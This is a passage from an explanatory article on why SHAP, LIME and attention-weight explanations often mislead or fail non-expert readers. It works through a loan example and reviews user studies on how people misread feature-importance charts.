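# Why feature importance and attention explanations often fail non-expert users

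## What are feature importance and attention explanations?

Feature importance and attention explanations are two common ways to account for the output of a machine-learning model, a program whose rules are fitted to past examples rather than written by a programmer. A feature importance explanation gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. An attention explanation shows how heavily a language model weighted each word in its internal calculation. Both belong to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make such models understandable. Developers were the first to use these methods, to check and debug their own models. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) notes that managers, auditors and other decision-makers increasingly use the same explanations. Critics object that, for people without training in machine learning, these explanations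 are too complex or answer the wrong question.

Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications. The model takes in facts about the applicant, such as income, existing debt and years in their current job, and each of these inputs is a feature. In other models, a feature may be a word in a text or a patch of an image. The bank's model predicts the applicant's chance of approval. The average prediction across all applicants is 60%. For one applicant with a low income and large debts, the model predicts 20%, and the bank refuses the loan.

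A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as this refusal. A global explanation ranks the features by how much they count across all the bank's applicants. The two can disagree without either being wrong. Debt may hardly matter across all applicants, because few of them owe much, and still account for most of this refusal. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that is important overall may be unimportant near a particular case, and the reverse.

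### Dividing a prediction among its features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method for producing local scores based on an idea from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who contributed to it. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. It divides the difference between the average prediction and the prediction being explained among the features.

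Suppose the bank's model used only two features, income and debt. The predicted chance of approval is 60%, the average, when neither is known. It is 50% when only income is known, 45% when only debt is known, and 20% when both are known. The effect of income depends on the order in which the features are added. Income lowers the applicant's chance by 10 percentage points if it is added first, but by 25 if it is added after debt.

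| Order | Change when income becomes known | Change when debt becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 60% to 50%: −10 | 50% to 20%: −30 |
| Debt first, then income | 45% to 20%: −25 | 60% to 45%: −15 |
| Average | −17.5 | −22.5 |

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the possible orders of adding the features. Income gets (−10 − 25)/2 = −17.5 percentage points and debt gets (−15 − 30)/2 = −22.5, which add up to the 40-point drop.

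Adding income's 17.5 points back to the 20% gives 37.5%, which is not the model's prediction in any of the four situations. The −17.5 also includes more than income's own effect. Income by itself takes off 10 points and debt by itself takes off 15, but the two together take off 40. The 15 points beyond their sum come from the combination, and the Shapley rule splits them evenly, 7.5 to each feature. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, acknowledge that one number per feature combines a feature's own effect with its interactions. They offer a fuller version that separates the two, which for this loan would report −10 for income, −15 for debt and −15 for the pair.

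For any number of features N, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/N!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all N! orders, S is the set of features that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. Two features have two orders. Ten have 3,628,800. Software therefore estimates the scores from a sample, or takes a shortcut that the structure of the model allows. Lundberg and colleagues found such a shortcut for models made of decision trees, and it gives exact values.

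Lundberg and Lee justify this rule with a uniqueness proof. Among methods that add up one score per feature, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. First, the scores and the average prediction must sum to the prediction being explained. Second, a feature absent from the case must get a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes the same or more, whatever the other inputs are, its score must not fall. These conditions govern the arithmetic and don't address how a reader will interpret the scores.

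The hand calculation also assumed that a prediction exists "with only income known", but the bank's model cannot run with the debt field blank. Software fills the blank with the debts of other applicants and averages the results. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways of doing this. One draws debts only from people with the same income, and it can give a score to a feature that has no effect on the model's output because that feature tends to go along with one that does. The other draws debts from everybody, regardless of income, and so runs the model on combinations that hardly ever occur and that it never learned to handle. One refusal can therefore have two different sets of SHAP scores, and the standard charts don't indicate which set they show.

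### The charts

For a single applicant, the simplest picture is a bar chart with one bar per feature, such as debt at −22.5 and income at −17.5. A waterfall plot draws the same numbers as a staircase that starts at the average of 60%, steps down for each feature and ends at 20%. *AcME* (2021) describes each score in such a plot as a force that raises or lowers the estimate, but notes that the plot doesn't show how a feature's values are distributed. The applicant can see that a debt of a certain size lowered the prediction, but not whether that debt is large compared with other applicants' debts.

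The global bar chart looks similar, but each bar shows the average of a feature's absolute scores (the scores without their minus signs), according to the documentation for SHAP's *bar plot*. If income lowers the prediction for one applicant by 17.5 points and raises it for another by 17.5, the bar for income has a length of 17.5. A long bar means that the feature changes predictions a lot, whether up or down.

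The beeswarm plot also shows the direction of each effect. Each feature has a row, and each person has one dot in every row. A dot lies to the right if the feature raised that person's prediction and to the left if it lowered it, and larger effects place the dot further from zero. Dots pile up where many fall on the same spot. A dot's colour shows the person's value for that feature, with blue for low and red for high. In the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, a model uses 1990s census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Age is in the top row, and the blue dots for young people lie to the left, which means their age lowered their predicted chance of earning that much.

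The beeswarm plot shows rare large effects that the bar chart hides by averaging over everyone. Lundberg and colleagues drew both charts for a model of the risk of death, built on the records of 14,407 people. In the beeswarm, many medical test results have long tails to the right, meaning that they matter little for most people but a great deal for a few.

The drawback of a beeswarm plot is how much it shows at once. Truss and colleagues point out that it uses position and colour to convey importance, direction, size of effect and the density of the data. The refused applicant would have two dots, both left of centre, but the income dot would be blue (a low income) and the debt dot red (a high debt). *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects to this use of colour because SHAP's charts also use red and blue for a positive or negative influence on the prediction. The applicant's debt, which counts against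 the loan, is therefore red in the beeswarm plot but blue in a chart that colours by influence. For explaining one patient's risk, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends the waterfall plot over the beeswarm, and it warns that a small but clinically important group of patients can disappear among the dots of the majority.

Units also complicate these explanations. The loan example uses percentage points, but many published charts use log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not. The beeswarm plot of mortality risk in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) uses log odds. In log odds, the loan example's fall from 60% to 20% is about 1.79, a number few loan applicants could interpret.

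### LIME

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, produces a similar-looking list in a different way. It makes many altered copies of the case, for a text by deleting some of its words, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a short linear formula to the model's outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and reports the weights in that formula. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A preset limit keeps the list to a few items. Unlike SHAP scores, the weights need not add up to the gap between this prediction and the average, because they describe a simple approximation of the model near one case. If the model is strongly non-linear even near that case, no short linear formula may fit it. The two methods are still related,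 since Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular way of weighting the copies makes a regression like LIME's return the Shapley values. Ribeiro and colleagues also thought that lay readers might be more comfortable with a small number of weighted features than with the kinds of model that practitioners can read.

### Attention weights and coloured words

Attention is part of how most modern language models work, and its use as an explanation was a by-product. These models hold a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text, which is a word or part of a word. Attention mixes information from some positions into others. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced it for translation. Before producing each French word, the network gave every English word a weight and drew on the English words in proportion to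 their weights. The paper also showed these weights as a grid, with the English sentence along one side, the French along the other, and lighter squares for larger weights. The grid is easy to follow and looks much like an explanation. For "European Economic Area", for example, the light squares run in reverse order because French puts the noun first.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made attention the core of the transformer, a network design that dispenses with the older method of passing through a text word by word. Each position gets three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the model multiplies its query with the key of every position, number by number, and adds up the products, which yields one score per position. It divides the scores by the square root of the length of the key vectors, so that they do not grow too large.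 A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that are all positive and sum to one. The new content of the position is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of the whole text stacked into tables Q, K and V, and d for the length of a key, all this fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For example, a model classifying the review "loved the film" might compute scaled scores of 2 for "loved", 0 for "the" and 1 for "film" at the position it uses to make its prediction. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The resulting weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so two thirds of the mixture comes from the value vector of "loved".

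To turn this into an explanation, a designer tints each word in proportion to its weight, so "loved" might get a strong colour, "film" a pale one, and "the" almost none. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe such a heatmap over a film review in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, where a model that predicts five stars might put larger weights on "loved" and "good" than on "and" or "movie". The tint leaves out the value vectors, which are half of the calculation, and most of the weights. The standard model of Vaswani and colleagues has eight attention heads working in parallel in every layer, and the part that reads the input has six layers, which makes 48 tables of weights. For a text of twenty positions, each table holds 400 numbers, or 19,200 in all, but a coloured sentence can show only twenty. Someone has to pick a head, a layer and a position, or average over them. Vaswani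 and colleagues' own pictures show such choices. One traces the links of the word "making" in the fifth layer, with a separate colour for each head. Researchers have long disputed whether such a tint explains the prediction at all.

A saliency display is a text or image with its high-scoring parts marked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several sources for the scores besides attention weights: SHAP, LIME, deleting a word to see how the output changes, and calculating how sensitive the output is to small shifts in a word's vector. The resulting displays can look identical. They also share the limit that the loan example showed for income and debt. In Sun's running example, a model checks a claim about the Rodney King riots against a passage of evidence, and the highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The appearance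 of "Rodney" in both texts supports the claim, but marking words one at a time cannot express that match.

### The readers

Writers on explainable AI divide its audience in several ways. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) divided it into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and its users included both the people who operate a system and the people whose cases it decides. Later work tends to separate those two groups. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists model developers, who want to improve or debug a model; decision-makers, who want to know how far to trust it; and impacted groups, who may want to contest a decision or learn how to get a better one. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, reports a division by knowledge into AI experts, data experts and AI novices. Data experts know the field in which the model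 is used but little about AI.

Together, these schemes give four kinds of reader. Model developers know how the model was built and can go back to the data when a score looks wrong. Professionals such as doctors and loan officers use a model's output in their work and can check an explanation against their knowledge of the field. The flu example from Ribeiro and colleagues depends on this, since a doctor already knows which symptoms point to flu. Everyday users consult a model for their own purposes, often without knowing much about the model or the field. Decision subjects, such as loan applicants, may never use the system themselves, but someone else uses its output to make decisions about them. A non-expert, or lay user, is anyone without training in machine learning. This includes both cardiologists and loan applicants, who differ enough that findings about one group may not hold for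 the other. *Information That Matters* (2024) treats expert users from the field and decision subjects as separate audiences for this reason, and finds that research had not yet looked closely at what either group wants to know.

The roles can overlap, as when the cardiologist applies for a mortgage. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that they can also have competing needs, since regulators and auditors look for a degree of formality that may conflict with the simplicity end users want or the efficiency that matters to developers.

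### Faithful, plausible, understood

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the difference with a system that forecasts rain. An explanation that mentions atmospheric pressure is plausible. But if the system actually based its forecast on the anger of the god of thunder, a faithful explanation would have to include that, and the system's designers would badly need to know it.

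For decision subjects, the dangerous explanation is one that is plausible but unfaithful, meaning it seems right but misrepresents how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives such an explanation with a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They call this possibly the worst case. Asking the judge whether the explanation seems right would not help. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

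Researchers test an explanation's faithfulness on the model itself. Sun describes two standard checks for highlighted text. To test comprehensiveness, researchers delete the highlighted words and see whether the model's confidence falls. To test sufficiency, they keep only those words and see whether the prediction stays the same. Neither check is conclusive, because text with words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere.

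Usefulness is a separate property, because an explanation can improve users' decisions without reflecting how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve.

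Researchers measure whether a reader has understood an explanation in two ways, which can give different results. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand. Truss and colleagues, for instance, asked participants to rate their understanding on a five-point scale, and they note that their design could not measure people's mental models objectively. Measured comprehension is how well people answer questions that have right answers. For example, an experimenter can show a reader the two bars for the refused loan, ask which feature lowered the prediction more, and mark the reply.

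A stricter test is forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. People see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and must predict the model's output. Questions about a chart test only whether someone has read it. If the scores are unfaithful, a reader may answer every question correctly and still be wrong about why the bank's model rejected the applicant. Forward simulation compares answers with the model's actual output, so a misleading explanation can lead even a careful reader to answer incorrectly.

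## Why are they said to be made for engineers rather than for the people who receive them?

The best-known version of this criticism is *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017). The subtitle alludes to a book by Alan Cooper, who argued that software is often hard to use because programmers design it for themselves. Miller and colleagues argued that AI researchers were doing the same with explanations. The experts who best understood a model were deciding what counted as a good explanation of it, though such experts are badly placed to judge what would help anyone else.

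To check this, Miller and colleagues went through a reading list that researchers in the field had compiled for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers on the topic, 11 cited no social-science research on how people explain things, and only one built its method on such research. Four used data from human behaviour to evaluate their explanations. The sample is small, and Miller and colleagues offered it only as an illustration. It included the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues that introduced LIME. That paper scored zero for its use of social science, but Miller and colleagues praised it because Ribeiro's team had run its own experiments with people. The charge that explanations are made for engineers therefore fits LIME only in part.

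### How people explain things to one another

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and sets out what the field had overlooked. It covers everyday explanations, which account for particular events rather than general laws.

Everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative, which Miller calls the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either. A contrast also shortens the answer. To explain why a program labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to mention the six legs, without describing the wings and eyes.

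Explanations are also selective. People give and expect only one or two causes, and they favour causes that are unusual, close to the event or under someone's control. They find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless a cause explains it. Explanation is social too, since the explainer adjusts to what the listener already believes and the listener can ask follow-up questions.

Miller therefore distinguishes explaining an event from listing its causes, and thinks much work in explainable AI only lists causes. A SHAP chart is one such list. For most AI models, Miller thinks it is unreasonable to expect a lay user to interpret a list of causes, however it is presented.

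The theory has its own weaknesses. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question implies a contrast with some alternative. Someone who is merely curious may want the whole causal story. The research also describes the explanations people like, which do not always inform them. Miller and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred simple explanations to more probable ones more strongly than was warranted. An explanation designed to suit that preference could be plausible but unfaithful.

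### The argument, premise by premise

The complaint rests on four premises:

1. Engineers developed these explanations for their own work and remain their main users.
2. People without training in machine learning have different skills and ask different questions.
3. An explanation helps its readers only if they can follow it, it bears on their question, and the conclusions they draw from it are true.
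4. Researchers seldom test explanations on the people meant to receive them, so failures go unnoticed.

Premise 1, that feature importance and attention explanations are made for engineers, does not by itself show that they will often fail non-experts, because a tool made for engineers might also suit loan applicants. But it does make failure more likely, and it has the most direct evidence of any premise.

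### Who used the explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Feature importance was the most common technique in use, and Shapley values were its most common form. The usual readers were machine-learning engineers, followed by specialists such as loan officers and content moderators. The scores did not reach end users. One firm that served lenders turned Shapley values into percentages, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Risk analysts reviewed the percentages and loan decision-makers could consult them. The firm hoped to show them to applicants eventually but had not yet done so.

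The organisations had several reasons for withholding explanations from users. The explanations often clashed with what specialists knew, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern. Some techniques were too slow to run on demand, and some risked exposing private data. None of these reasons concerns whether a lay reader could understand the explanations. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a body that promotes good practice, so they may not be typical.

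Later interviews in industry suggest the same. In *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), interviewees described end users without AI knowledge as uninterested in a model's details. The study concludes that explanations must be in the language of the people who use them.

### What developers write for patients

In *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can write for non-experts when asked to. Their 124 participants were students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, and 63% had worked or interned as data scientists or done research in the field. They had to explain a hypothetical device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by poorly managed diabetes. A nurse or volunteer would photograph the patient's eye with a smartphone, and a model would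 grade the disease from 0 to 4. Each participant designed web pages explaining the system in general and one specific diagnosis, which was about eight hours' work.

Almost all participants (98%) explained the diagnosis by marking regions of the eye image, usually with a ready-made tool and often without saying how to read the result. Yet 80% named medical professionals among their intended readers, and 45% named patients. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a string of numbers. The researchers judged only 2% of the solutions clear and accessible to non-technical users.

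The experiment also varied whether participants received a one-sentence policy or a detailed list of requirements, and which of two purposes, if any, the policy gave. The detailed list asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, but this made no detectable difference to how accessible the explanations were. It did prompt more participants to describe how to report problems. Thirty-one participants claimed to have evidence that their text was clear and accessible, but the researchers agreed with only two of them. One participant objected that engineers should be working on actual systems instead of writing documentation.

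Abba Omar and colleagues attribute this to a failure to imagine the reader. The course may have contributed, since it taught mostly technical methods, with a practical session on one of them, and nothing about the disease or how to talk to patients. A company might also employ designers for this work. The 2% figure is the researchers' own judgment, because no patient or nurse read the explanations. The experiment is good evidence that technically trained people default to technical explanations, but it did not measure what patients would have understood.

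### How often anyone asks the readers

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) is the usual citation for premise 4. The team found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature, and 253 of them contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people. The team read those 253 and found that 128 reported some kind of human study, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

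The percentage is almost certainly too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It would miss the standard phrase "user study", as well as an abstract that reports an experiment with 200 participants. Nobody checked the other 18,001 papers for missed studies. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share only to 7%. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five evaluated with users, nearly thirty times the percentage from the search. Miller and colleagues counted four papers with empirical testing on Miller's workshop list, but Suh and colleagues mistakenly say there were none.

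One in five is still low for a field whose explanations are meant to be understood, and some of the studies are weak. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part. Some had only two or three specialists as participants, and in some the participants did little more than say whether an explanation seemed explainable.

### Three versions of the charge

Premise 3 sets three conditions, and critics disagree about which of them these explanations fail. The complexity criticism is that lay readers lack the skills to follow the explanation. The mismatch criticism is that they could follow it, but it does not address what they wanted to know. The unreliability criticism is that the explanation misdescribes the model or supports less than readers infer from it. A clearer chart would help with complexity, but it would do little for a mismatch and could make an unreliable score more persuasive.

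**Complexity.** Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparables XAI* that feature scores and similar techniques require numeracy and practice with graphs, and were developed mainly for engineers and data scientists. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* gives a SHAP explanation sent to a lay applicant as an example of a bad reason for refusing credit. It also imagines a credit officer who receives SHAP scores for twenty features, cannot make sense of them and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. Both examples are illustrations, not findings. Comprehension tests could settle whether complexity is the problem. If it is, non-experts should misread the charts more than trained readers do, and should improve when someone simplifies the same numbers or teaches them to read the display.

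SHAP has a built-in point of comparison, the average prediction. Kumar and colleagues point out that the scores explain why a prediction differs from that average, which may not be an outcome anyone expected, or even one that any real case receives. Suppose the bank in the loan example approves everyone with a prediction above 50%. The scores account for the 40-point gap to the average, but the applicant wants to know about the 30 points between 20% and approval. The applicant can't tell from either score whether paying off the debt would have been enough.

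The applicant's question is also ambiguous. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* distinguishes why the system refused credit from why the applicant is not creditworthy. A model can predict accurately from features that only correlate with the real causes of missed payments, so its feature importance scores apply only to the system's behaviour.

Kumar and colleagues also object to dividing credit among every feature, and borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Beetles of one species grow long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. Lipton argues that when a beetle has both, people will explain its long wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary and the temperature was. The Shapley rule gives the temperature two thirds of the credit and each mutation one sixth. This favours the necessary cause, but readers must still work out for themselves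 that it is a different kind of cause.

To test the mismatch version, researchers would have to find out what people want to know before showing them a chart. The results would support it if readers interpreted the chart correctly but still could not answer their own question, and would count against it if readers had wanted a ranking of factors. Abba Omar and colleagues report that end users tend not to want technical detail and would rather know that a model is in use, what data it draws on and who has audited it. But those users also assumed that they would not understand the detail, so the finding does not separate mismatch from complexity. Asking people what they want may also not work well. In a clinical project described in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), interviews about what explanations users needed gave no useful results. The developers learned more by watching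 people react to an early working prototype, and users began to say what they needed only after seeing it.

**Unreliability.** The critique of Shapley values by Kumar and colleagues is the main example here, and part of it works on the loan model. Suppose the bank's data contain a second feature that always matches debt exactly, such as the same debt in another currency. The predictions for every applicant stay the same. If the software fills in unknown features by drawing on similar applicants, the scores change:

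| Features counted | Income | Debt | Copy of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | −17.5 | −22.5 | none |
| Income, debt and the copy | −20 | −10 | −10 |

Income has replaced debt as the main reason for the refusal, although the bank has not changed how it treats applicants. The two debt scores now add up to −20, not the earlier −22.5. Real data seldom contain exact copies of a feature, but many features overlap, and someone has to decide which ones to count separately.

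Scores can also mislead when a model multiplies its features. If a model's output is the product of two independent features that each average zero, a case with values of 1 and 10 has an output of 10, and each feature gets a score of 5. The equal split is defensible because neither feature contributes anything without the other. But a reader could wrongly conclude that a one-unit change in either would have the same effect, when raising the 1 to 2 adds 10 to the output and raising the 10 to 11 adds only 1.

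Scores can also mislead someone about how to change an input to get a better result. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one input, x, and the output 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, while the average output is 0, so x has a score of +2. They might conclude that increasing x would raise the output further, but at x = 2 the output drops to 1.

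*Regional Explanations* (2026) describes how a feature's contributions can cancel out. If a feature raises the prediction by 10 points when it comes first and lowers it by 10 when it comes second, its score is zero even though it affects the outcome. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which a feature that matters to the prediction gets a score of zero while features that do not matter get higher scores.

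Most of these examples were constructed, so they show that the scores can mislead, but not how often they do so in a working credit model. The unreliability version would gain support if researchers regularly found such errors in deployed systems and readers acted on them. It would lose support if the scores held up when researchers altered the features, and if readers' conclusions about the model turned out to be right. Deliberate abuse is a separate risk. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the artificial cases that SHAP generates, so the explanations hid the discrimination.

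### Should they be for engineers?

Explanations made for engineers can still benefit the people affected by a model. The data scientists Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to debug models, watch for changes in the data after launch, and pass the internal audits that financial regulators require. At one company, heatmaps showed that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. A loan applicant benefits if the bank's engineers catch a mistake like that, even if the applicant never sees a chart.

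This is a good defence of the methods, but it does not cover an organisation that presents the same charts as openness towards the people it makes decisions about, or that must by law give those people reasons. It also depends on engineers reading the charts correctly. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. They also describe a company meeting in which managers approved of a model because its top features matched their intuitions, while a data scientist put the surprising ones down to "a lot of complex math". Unreliable scores are a problem for engineers too, though they can at least check the model.

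### Calls for a change of direction

Recent critics agree that the field should change course but disagree on the direction. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* argues that researchers should decide an explanation's purpose, reader and setting before choosing a method, and supports requiring developers to disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators. It defines a good explanation by how well it fits the recipient's mental model, their working picture of how something behaves. That definition should also require explanations to be faithful to the system, since a false one may fit the recipient's mental model very well.

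Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and would largely give up on explaining opaque models to users after the fact. They reason that if a simplified account matched the model completely, the model would no longer be opaque, so any such account must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But if faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg hold, a partial account can still be accurate enough for a particular question. Afroogh and colleagues propose instead that qualified experts test and certify a system's outputs, and they keep the study of a model's internals for technical analysis. Certification could assure the refused applicant that the bank's model is generally sound, but it would not explain why the model turned them down.

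Another option is to use models that people can inspect directly. *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research needs firmer foundations before it produces more methods, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners. Nine used only such models, so they had no separate explanation to check for faithfulness. This avoids the problem of unreliable explanations, but a lay reader may still find the model hard to follow.

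*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) keeps the aim that Afroogh and colleagues would drop. Its method starts from users' common-sense reasoning instead of feature scores and uses language models to write the explanations. In a trial on spotting fake online reviews, users found these narratives more insightful, but how well an explanation worked depended on the task and the evidence people usually relied on.

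## What do non-experts misread in a feature importance chart?

The refused applicant's chart has two bars, −22.5 for debt and −17.5 for income. In experiments, most people can pick out the longest bars on a chart like this. They make more mistakes when they use the scores to predict what would happen if an input changed, or how the model treats other people.

### Misreadings of the loan chart

One mistake is to read a score as the gain from changing the feature. The applicant sees −17.5 for income and expects a better income to add 17.5 points. If the debt stays the same and the software draws the income from other applicants instead, the average prediction is 45%, a gain of 25 points. For debt, the score is −22.5 and the equivalent gain is 30 points. Both gains are larger than the scores suggest because improving either feature removes all 15 points of their combined effect, while each score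 includes only half of those points. The 25 points are also an average over many possible incomes, so a particular pay rise might add more, or nothing.

Readers can also misread the minus signs. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes a reader who sees that a feature lowered the prediction and wrongly concludes that its value should go up. A higher income would help the applicant, but more debt would presumably hurt them further, even though both bars are negative. The applicant knows which way to move each one from general knowledge about lending, but that might not help with a less familiar feature, such as the age of the oldest bank account.

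Readers may also take a high score to mean that the feature causes the outcome in real life. Suppose people with large debts often have unstable jobs, and they miss payments only when they lose those jobs. The model may still rely on debt, because debt predicts missed payments. If the applicant's parents paid off the debt, the prediction would rise, but the applicant would be no more likely to keep up with the loan. *EUCA* (2021), which tested several forms of explanation on end users, reports that all participants grasped feature scores intuitively but some treated them as causes. One participant, thinking about how to improve their health, said the scores meant "you could target the biggest factors". Others assumed that features act independently. In the loan example, they would overlook the 15 points that come from the combination. Specialists make similar mistakes. *Local Additive Feature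 Attribution* (2026) lists three unsupported causal statements from published research, including the claim that one more unit of a feature would change the prediction by its score.

A plain bar chart may also leave out the average prediction from which the scores are measured. If the bank's other applicants were worse off and the average was 30% instead of 60%, the scores for the same 20% prediction would add up to −10 points instead of −40. Readers who don't know this baseline may subtract the scores from 100% or from the approval threshold. They may also assume that the model ignores a feature whose bar is close to zero, when this applicant's value for it may just be typical.

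Another mistake is to treat one case as a guide to all the others. The applicant might tell a friend that the bank cares most about debt. The friend owes nothing, and the bank's decision about them may depend mostly on income or years in the job.

### Size, direction and addition

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested what people can read from three of the standard charts: the bar chart, the waterfall plot and the force plot. A force plot shows all the contributions in one horizontal strip, with those that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other. Their model predicted house prices in Boston from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. They recruited 267 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw explanations for two houses, in two of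 the three formats.

Participants answered nine questions about each chart. Two were about size, such as whether a feature was among the three most important. Four were about direction, and three were about addition, such as the combined effect of two features. The table gives a typical participant's chance of answering correctly, calculated from the coefficients of the statistical model Collaris and colleagues fitted to the answers.

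| Chart | Size | Direction | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

Participants did well on size. On addition, the waterfall plot's advantage over the bar chart was not statistically significant overall, though its staircase should have helped. Participants did worst with the force plot, mainly when they saw it first. Collaris and colleagues then altered the waterfall and force plots, for example by running the waterfall plot from top to bottom instead of bottom to top. Scores hardly changed when they tested the new versions on another 279 people.

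The low scores on the direction questions probably understate how well people can tell whether a bar points left or right. Two of the four questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. SHAP scores alone cannot answer that, but 91% of the participants, who were educated adults, expected the price to rise or fall according to the feature's importance. This is the same mistake as expecting 17.5 points from a better income. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants relied on common sense, such as the knowledge that crime makes a house cheaper, in which case they were describing the housing market rather than the model.

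One addition question was also needlessly hard. It asked for the smallest set of features that would take the price above a certain value, and many people seem to have missed the word "smallest". Without that requirement, 52% would have been right. Collaris and colleagues reached the same main findings when they repeated their analysis without this question and the worst of the direction questions.

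People without training seem comfortable with part of SHAP's arithmetic. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* describes a small test in which 34 online workers saw a decision tree that predicted the risk of a disease from fever and cough. They divided the credit for the prediction between the two symptoms however they liked, and the most common answer was the equal split that SHAP gives. Someone reading a chart has the harder task of working back from the scores to the model, because many different models could produce the same two bars.

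### Filling in what the chart leaves out

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) distinguished between what people understand from a chart and what they wrongly add to it. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants read about a home health system that uses seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict a person's risk of a chronic disease. Each saw four kinds of explanation, including a bar chart of global feature importance, which does not show whether a measurement raises or lowers the risk.

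For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could judge one from the chart, for example that the model uses all seven measurements and relies most on glucose. The chart did not contain the answer to the other, for example that a higher BMI and more insulin would increase the predicted risk, so the correct response was always "cannot infer".

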